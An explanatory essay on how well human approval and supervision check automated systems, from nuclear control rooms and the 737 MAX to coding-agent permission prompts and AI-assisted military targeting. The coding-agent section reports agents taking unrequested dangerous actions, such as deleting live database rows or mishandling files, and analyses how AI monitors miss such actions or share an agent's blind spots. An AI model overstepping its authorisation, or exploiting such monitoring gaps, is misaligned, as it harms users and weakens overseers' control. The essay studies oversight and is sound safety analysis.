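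Accountability works by making people check more, so each decision takes longer even though the procedure has no extra steps. It can't help an analyst whose queue leaves no time to check. Accountability for only one kind of error can also push people towards the opposite error. If the bank disciplines analysts for blocking honest customers but never for releasing fraudulent payments, they will learn to release too many payments.

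### Planted errors

Airports use a more direct method, in which software inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was false. Screeners might otherwise go for years without seeing a bomb. The false images regularly give them something to find, and they learn at once when they have missed one.

Both explanations of automation bias suggest that planting wrong recommendations should work. It gives people a reason to keep looking and makes each check more likely to find an error. If the bank planted one wrong recommendation for every 50 real ones, the share of wrong recommendations would rise from 0.1% to about 2%. The analyst's average time per payment, including the wait, would rise from ten minutes to about eleven, a small increase compared with judging first.

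Feedback is probably essential when planting errors. Beck and colleagues gave half of their workers three wrong figures at the start, and it made no difference to how they handled the rest. Their published description mentions no feedback, so workers who missed those errors may never have learned of them. Planted errors may also lead reviewers to refuse more good recommendations, or to learn to recognise the fakes instead of the real errors. The bank also has to make sure that approving a planted block doesn't stop a real customer's card.

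A bank can also use planted errors to measure d. If it plants 50 wrong recommendations and its analysts catch 12, its approval step stops about a quarter of such errors. The bank can repeat the test with two minutes for each payment, then one minute, then 20 seconds, to find out how little time analysts can have before human approval is no longer worthwhile.

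## Can a supervisor take over when automation fails?

A human on the loop lets a system act and steps in when something goes wrong. This works only if the supervisor can take control before the harm is done.

### The five steps of a takeover

The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The action then needs time to take effect. A takeover succeeds only if

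notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time budget

The time a supervisor has to take over is counted from when the failure starts, which may be long before anyone knows about it. Suppose a bank installs an update that makes its fraud model block ten honest customers a minute. The count starts when the model begins blocking them, even if nobody notices until later.

| Step | What happens | Time |
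|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor sees that the number of blocked cards is unusually high | 20 minutes |
| Understand | The supervisor rules out a real wave of fraud and suspects the update | 15 minutes |
| Decide | The supervisor weighs the harm to customers against the fraud an older model would miss | 5 minutes |
| Act | The supervisor orders a return to the older model | 1 minute |
| Take effect | The older model loads and takes over | 4 minutes |

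By the end, the bank has blocked about 450 honest customers. An instant off switch would have prevented only the last four minutes of the incident, whereas an alarm after two minutes would have prevented 18 minutes of it.

A supervisor who is fast enough on average may still often be too slow. If takeover times follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about one in five takeovers will miss a 38-second deadline.

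### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why people may get worse at these steps as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a factory or power station, that often means watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that everyday work would have provided.

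Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner and struggle to tell whether the process is swinging because of the original fault or their own clumsy corrections.

Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

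Watching for rare failures is hard too. According to laboratory studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something uneventful for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe starts to leak, for example, a controller may keep the pressure normal by pumping harder, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the pump reaches its limit.

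When a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, so Bainbridge called this monitoring job impossible.

As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over. If the automation in a control room fails once every two years and five crews share the shifts equally, each crew will face a failure about once every ten years. If the failure rate halves, the gap grows to 20 years, and some operators may retire without seeing a real failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

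That training could include a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge opposed making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. The false threats in airport X-rays partly avoid this problem, because the software shows screeners afterwards which threats were false.

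### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper, and most experiments comparing several degrees of automation came later. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the predicted trade-off, which is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) should help while the automation works and make things worse when it fails. The "lumberjack" in the title refers to their comparison with a tree, which falls harder the higher it is.

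The group's 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, then checked whether the results followed the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

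| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, although the one for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The averages measure how consistently an outcome changed with automation, but not by how much. An experiment in which automation slowed recovery by a second could get the same score as one in which it doubled the number of crashes.

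*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA (Wickens, 2021), describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm. Participants steered the arm unaided, steered it along an on-screen line showing the best path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked for six trials, and the autopilot gave the best results. On the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the line into a table, and the collision warning also failed. Participants supervising the autopilot coped worst. Those who steered along the line had gained some of the benefit of automation in the earlier trials and lost little when it failed.

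A design that makes failures worse may still be better if failures are rare enough. Suppose more automation saves a plant $20,000 a year in routine errors but adds $500,000 to the loss from each failure. If the automation fails once in ten years, the added loss averages $50,000 a year, more than the plant saves. If it fails once in 100 years, the added loss averages only $5,000 a year. This assumes that each failure does the same damage however rare failures are. If Bainbridge is right, the damage may grow as operators get less practice.

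### Recommendations can weaken takeover too

Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that only helped people analyse a situation with automation that also helped choose or carry out an action. The trade-off was stronger in these six, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure.

In these experiments, the boundary lies between systems that give information and systems that recommend an action, which is earlier than the boundary between recommending and acting. A fraud score helps an analyst understand a payment, but software that displays "block this card" has already chosen an action, even if the analyst must still approve it. A bank that requires human approval but has software propose every decision may therefore still leave its analysts badly prepared to work without the software.

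One possible reason is that people remember things better when they have worked them out for themselves. An analyst who regularly chooses what to do has to keep track of the evidence, but one who approves suggestions can follow it less closely.

The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. The comparison also doesn't separate recommending an action from carrying it out, so we can't use it to estimate how much extra harm comes from removing the approval step.

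An air traffic experiment that Wickens describes gives more direct evidence about recommendations. Forty-eight people with air traffic control experience used software that suggested how to keep aircraft apart, and they could accept or reject each suggestion. After several sessions of perfect advice, the software suggested a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. People handled this first failure much worse than the earlier conflicts, even though the software could not act without their approval.

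Half of the participants also had a side view that pictured the aircraft's altitudes, which their normal radar display did not. They coped much better than the others with the bad suggestion and did slightly better when the advice was correct. The route drawn on the mazes helped people in a similar way, by letting them see an error without redoing the whole task.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

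In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and they doubt that the results apply to complex work. Only one of those four measured how people performed the main task after a failure. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no difference to their performance after the failure.

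Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that crews became more aware of the situation as automation increased. They did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because the automation, software that guided crews through procedures, kept working. The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. Software that helps people manage faults could well be useful when a valve breaks, but its usefulness then doesn't show what would happen if the software gave the wrong instructions.

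They also criticised the measurements. The crews identified which readings were important, but this didn't show whether they knew the values of those readings at the time. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference after a failure. But the crews' own ratings supported the trade-off, since they reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

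The reply is convincing on its main point, that a crew with working software and a broken valve faces a different problem from a crew whose software has failed. But the reply doesn't supply the missing evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces. For now, the laboratory results are a good reason to test a control room's own crews with failed software, but they can't predict how badly those crews would do.

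### Partly automated cars

Drivers supervise automation on a much larger scale. A partly automated car controls steering and speed in some conditions, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partly automated driving with manual driving.

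The differences below are in standardised units, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the automation on, drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more (0.51) and spent more time on other activities, such as using a phone (0.28). Overall, their mental workload hardly changed.

The evidence is strongest for where drivers looked. The effect on other activities was large in simulators (0.76), but that result came from only three groups of participants, and the effect on real roads was small and not statistically significant (0.11). Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies showing no effect on workload or other activities were less likely to be published, but they found no such signs for where drivers looked.

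On this evidence, drivers did not find supervising clearly easier than driving, and they watched the road less. Many people would expect supervision to be easier and to leave spare attention for spotting hazards. Watching the road less mainly threatens the first step of a takeover. The analysis left out studies that looked only at takeovers, so it doesn't show how quickly drivers regained control or how many crashed.

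### Thirty-eight seconds at Arkansas Nuclear One

In April 2010, workers were restarting a reactor at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power station, after refuelling. According to *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event* (Beaulieu, 2010), a draft safety notice for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reactor was producing about 20% of its full power, but instruments that measure neutrons showed about 30%. Technicians therefore had to recalibrate the instruments.

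The plant's automatic control system used these instruments to decide when to move the control rods, which reduce a reactor's power when inserted and raise it when withdrawn. The procedure therefore required an operator to put the rods under manual control first. A technician said they were ready to switch the system to manual. The operator replied that it was in manual, but the rods were still under automatic control.

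When the technicians adjusted the instruments, the control system responded by withdrawing the rods for about 38 seconds. Power and coolant pressure rose until a separate protection system shut the reactor down automatically. According to Beaulieu, the operators did not have time to finish diagnosing the problem and intervene. An NRC event notification (2010) records that all the control rods went fully back in and that no other safety system activated.

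Throughout those 38 seconds, the operators could have vetoed the automation by switching the rods to manual or shutting the reactor down. But they first had to realise that the rods were moving by themselves, which they had just said could not happen. In practice they were out of the loop for this event, and a fixed limit on power and pressure did what their veto was supposed to do.

Operators might have been able to use the veto if they had been trained to shut down first and diagnose later, because they could then have skipped most of the "understand" step. This approach would cause some unnecessary shutdowns, which a power station can usually tolerate. Pilots in flight have no equivalent option, because they have to keep flying while they work out what is wrong.

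### The 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to improve its handling when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. When triggered by a sensor on either side of the aircraft, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could counter each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Another pair of switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser at all.

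In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights shortly after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, draws on the investigations' preliminary findings.

On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered each push, though only partially for the last few. Each veto applied to a single push, and to prevent further ones they needed to use the cutoff switches.

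Another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same sensor fault. They noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and turned off its power with the cutoff switches. When the captain turned the power back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew flew on by hand. This shows that a takeover was possible in the time available, but not that a designer could count on every crew to manage it.

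The pilots of the second flight that crashed, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, intervened but did not restore normal flight. They discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. Cutting the power did not undo the movement MCAS had already made, so the nose still tended to drop and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the stabiliser responded to the pilots' electric switches, which suggests the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

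Boeing assumed, as US guidance allowed, that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on those flights therefore had to recognise the stabiliser problem amid several alarms that were missing from the test.

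The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that might accompany it. The agency stressed in a press release that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The case against Boeing's assumption holds whether or not better pilots could have saved the aircraft, because a design that needs one particular response is unsafe if three crews respond to the same kind of fault in three different ways.

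### Matching the takeover to the time available

Bainbridge proposed a sensible way to decide when to rely on a human takeover. If a process can safely be left for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that develop more slowly than this but still too fast for an operator to work out what is happening, operators can gain time with responses practised until they require little thought, provided that those responses cover every type of failure.

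The handover itself also needs to be designed. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that AI should get more control over nuclear reactors only if the risk of passing control between machine and human is acceptable. They list ways this can go wrong. For instance, the machine may signal for help too late, or the person may keep watching a warning instead of acting on it. A person may also make matters worse by taking over when nothing is wrong or without knowing the state of the reactor.

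An organisation can test for these problems by staging failures without warning the staff, with all the alarms of a real event. It should time each step separately, since a new display may shorten the "understand" step but not the "take effect" step. It should look at the slowest crews as well as the average. If crews have 38 seconds to respond and one crew in five needs longer, one failure in five will not get a timely response, even if every crew has a stop button.

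## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for permission?

Someone who supervises an automatic system has to notice problems without being prompted. Approving actions should be easier, because the system stops and shows the person each one before it takes effect. Anthropic, which sells an AI coding agent, has measured how often people stop a dangerous action when asked to approve it.

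### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that can edit files and run commands on a computer. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a failing test. The model writes a command to run the test, and the program runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This continues until the test passes or the agent gives up.

A permission prompt pauses this loop. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the software stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and waits for the user to approve. Users can also ask for a plan first. According to the product's documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent then studies the code and proposes changes, and normally can't edit anything until the user accepts the plan. The user is then approving a whole approach rather than a single command.

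### What approval rates show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, which researchers call approval fatigue.

The 97% is weak evidence for this, since most commands are probably harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to an automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired but still approves about 99% of them (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

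The rejected plans are also hard to interpret. To reject a plan in Claude Code, the user chooses to keep planning and says what to change, so many rejections may concern the software's design rather than danger. The rejections do suggest that people read plans. A plan explains what the agent intends, whereas most permission prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies these one-line prompts as the least informative.

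What users say and do is better evidence of fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed, and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

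Many people also turn the prompts off. In June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do to their files. (Some reports fit both descriptions.)

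People who turn off permission prompts may still be supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

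### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The people blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). The published totals imply the following overlap.

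| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the check, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone, and achieving that gain would require people to answer every prompt.

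People also helped least with the commands that the check missed. They stopped six of the 116 it allowed, but would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. These commands were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

People blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose the timing at random, those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of people approved the dangerous command even early on, so reducing the number of prompts would help, but not enough.

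Even so, asking about fewer actions could help people stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent asks only about its riskiest actions, which include half of all the dangerous ones, and the reviewer keeps catching dangerous actions at the early rate of 17%. The reviewer would then stop 8.5% of all dangerous actions. If the agent asked about everything and the rate fell to 5%, the reviewer would stop only 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, but it did not test the idea on people.

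Permission prompts also take a lot of time for each dangerous command they catch. If one prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command and a person blocks 13.6% of those commands, they have to answer about 7,400 prompts for each one they block. At five seconds a prompt, that takes about ten hours.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells both the agent and the check, and it published these results to support making the check the default. It also chose a comparison that favored the check in some ways. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

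Anthropic also did not report how often the check would have blocked the testers' harmless commands. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that, among 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Users reject 3% of permission prompts, so the check's high catch rate doesn't seem to come from blocking far more actions than people do, although the two figures come from different sets of actions.

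The same post reports a lower catch rate for 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which an agent trying to be helpful attempted something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but treated a vague instruction from the user as consent.

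That weakness is much more serious when instructions are ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits on how to reach it were not. Of the actions it reviewed, the check missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These figures don't describe ordinary use today, because the tasks were chosen to be difficult and the version tested was the one available in April. But the 89% result is for clearly dangerous commands, and nobody has measured how people would do on ambiguous ones.

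Anthropic's study is therefore strong evidence that typical users who click through prompts catch very little, but much weaker evidence about experts who carefully review a few important commands. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real work from May and June 2026. An AI model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, using a scale that counted deleting rows from a live database as serious harm. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

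These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in each mode, because they leave out sessions that were not flagged. For example, if there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, the safety systems might flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 sessions with the check, 72 of them with serious harm. The rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was slightly more common with the check. The real numbers may be very different, but Anthropic would have to publish the flagging rates to rule this out.

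Users also chose their own mode and whether to share their data. People may prefer manual approval for riskier projects, which would make it look worse than it is. A fair field test would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions or a random sample of them.

### An independent experiment

Nobody seems to have independently repeated the study of 1,053 testers. The closest comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

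People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third contained something to object to. Real coding prompts make the reviewer's job much harder in all three respects. Part of the failure in Anthropic's study may therefore come from how coding agents ask for permission, and better prompts might raise the human catch rate considerably.

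Another group worked with an AI reviewer that could allow an action or refer it to the person. The reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of them and approved the rest. If the reviewer had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) responds to Anthropic's results. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection from malicious instructions.

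### AI review as the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. It has since become the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI had released its automated reviewer for Codex as an option in April. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review, the reviewer denied seven, and three came back to a person. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, but they did not compare it with human approvers.

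Both changes turn a system that waits for people into one that acts with an AI in the loop. Coding rarely requires actions faster than people can approve them, so the argument for these changes depends on how many prompts people get and how few dangerous actions they catch.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. Its main criticism is that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control. Claude Code does leave some decisions to people, and these decisions differ in what they require of the person.

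**Approving plans.** People evidently push back on plans, and the planning stage is the best time to correct a misunderstanding. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that every command that follows is safe. An agent might copy customer records into a folder for testing and publish that folder an hour later, and each step could look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point about approval that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

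When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for permission. The user can also approve a blocked action, but an approval given in conversation must name the action and what makes it dangerous. This requirement seems wise, since people in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that the AI reviewer had referred to them. However, Yan's prompts did not warn that anything was wrong, and a clear warning might have led to more refusals.

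Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to live systems themselves. Users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands, but they have to decide in advance which commands matter. Another group in Yan's experiment set such rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that triggered a prompt. Salerno and colleagues warn that when software learns rules from past approvals, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

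### Would an AI reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

An agent may delete the wrong files because it misread an instruction, and an AI reviewer may misread the instruction in the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) raises this objection to AI code review. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but close to 10% if they had the same blind spots. Models from the same family have similar training, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

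Using another company's model should help, but perhaps not by much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that pairs of AI reviews reported. Of all the problems that either review found, both found 52.2% when the same model did both reviews, and 37% to 46% when different models did. Overlap in what the reviews found is only indirect evidence about what both missed. The paper also cites an analysis of over 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

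A reviewer can also adopt the agent's mistake by reading its reasoning. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes an AI monitor that Anthropic ran on the incidents where its models had affected real outside systems during tests. The monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Claude Code's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. This removes one source of shared error, though not errors that come from similar training.

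Anthropic later had Claude search 9.2 million transcripts, selected by a simpler scan, for more incidents of this kind. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a good sign, but Claude could have missed serious incidents of a kind it doesn't recognize.

The 1,053 planted commands can't settle the question either, because researchers chose them, whereas shared blind spots would appear in dangerous actions that the agent itself thought acceptable. The 52 real cases are more relevant. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands, but the sample is too small to show that the difference is real.

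Researchers could run a better test by collecting several hundred dangerous actions that agents proposed in real work, along with harmless ones, and having experts label them without seeing any model's verdict. They could then give all the actions to a reviewer model from the agent's own family, a reviewer model from another company, and programmers with enough time to check. If the first reviewer missed many more of its own family's mistakes than of another family's, the objection would be right. The test would also show whether careful people catch the cases that both models miss, which can't be learned from 1,053 people clicking through prompts.

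## How much judgment does human approval add in AI-assisted military targeting?

An officer who approves a bad target may kill people, and nobody can reverse the mistake. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the US military used AI to help choose targets and said that people made the decisions. How much that assurance means depends on what those people could check and how long they had to check it.

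### Software that nominates targets and weapons that choose them

Targeting software analyses intelligence and recommends what to attack, but a person must order the strike. An autonomous weapon acts rather than recommends. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in 2012 by the American research group FAS, covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer does not meet this definition, however advanced its guidance is.

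Some attacks fall close to the line between AI that recommends and AI that acts. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, people directed the drone towards the station, and its onboard AI then picked the exact object to hit, probably some propane tanks, without human approval.

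### From detection to strike

Before a strike, military staff have to find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it, choose a weapon and check that the attack is lawful. The US military now does much of this in the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch.

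The table draws mainly on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The reports of ranked targets and legal analysis come from the Washington Post and the Guardian, as summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Labels objects in satellite images and drone video | Confirm or correct the labels |
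| Identify | Combines many data sources on one map and summarises documents | Judge what the object is |
| Prioritise | Suggests targets, gives coordinates and ranks them | Decide which to pursue |
| Choose a weapon | Compares the available options by time, distance and fuel | Select one |
| Check the law | Reportedly assesses the legal grounds for a strike | Lawyers advise and a commander decides |
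| Strike and assess | Displays footage of the result | Order the strike and judge its effect |

Maven has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. According to CSIS, the two main uses of such models are letting analysts question the system in ordinary language and looking for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images.

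Maven therefore recommends actions as well as supplying information. As the experiments on takeovers suggested, such recommendations may leave officers with a weaker understanding of the evidence.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. They struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

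Claude's involvement also seems well established. Several sources familiar with the operations told CNN that tools like Claude had sifted intelligence to flag potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets. It is still unclear how many of the first 1,000 targets originated with software and how many were already on a list.

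Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. If he meant that a person ordered each strike, nothing in the public record contradicts him. But in that sense, an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who approves it at a glance both make a decision. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how often officers rejected the software's suggestions and what they examined before deciding. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

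### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 165 people, according to the legal analysis publication Just Security. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated intelligence.

No one has publicly shown that AI played a role in the mistake. According to Futurism, The New York Times reported that officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were at fault. Lyngaas wrote in May that AI's role was still unclear.

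In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), sources blamed human analysts for the strike. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US target list for years, and military lawyers scrutinise that list. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. Some sources were describing usual practice, not what they knew had happened in this case.

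If their account is right, the reviewers missed the school because they were checking old information against itself, not because they lacked time. They had a day or more, but they needed to compare a current photograph with an older one. Albergotti reports that the military has software that compares images pixel by pixel, but that reviewers usually request it after noticing something odd. The software would have helped most in a case like this one, where the reviewers had noticed nothing odd.

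### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members.

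The Guardian, which received the testimony before publication, quoted an officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The officer felt they added only a stamp of approval. According to Abraham's sources, the check often consisted of making sure the target was a man.

The officers also said a sample check had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the women among them, but the approval step would stop almost none of the mistakes involving men who shared a fighter's name or had acquired a fighter's old phone.

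Lack of time may not fully explain the 20-second reviews either. An officer who reviewed 60 targets a day at that speed would finish in 20 minutes. The officer may have had many other duties, but someone also seems to have decided that a longer check wasn't worthwhile.

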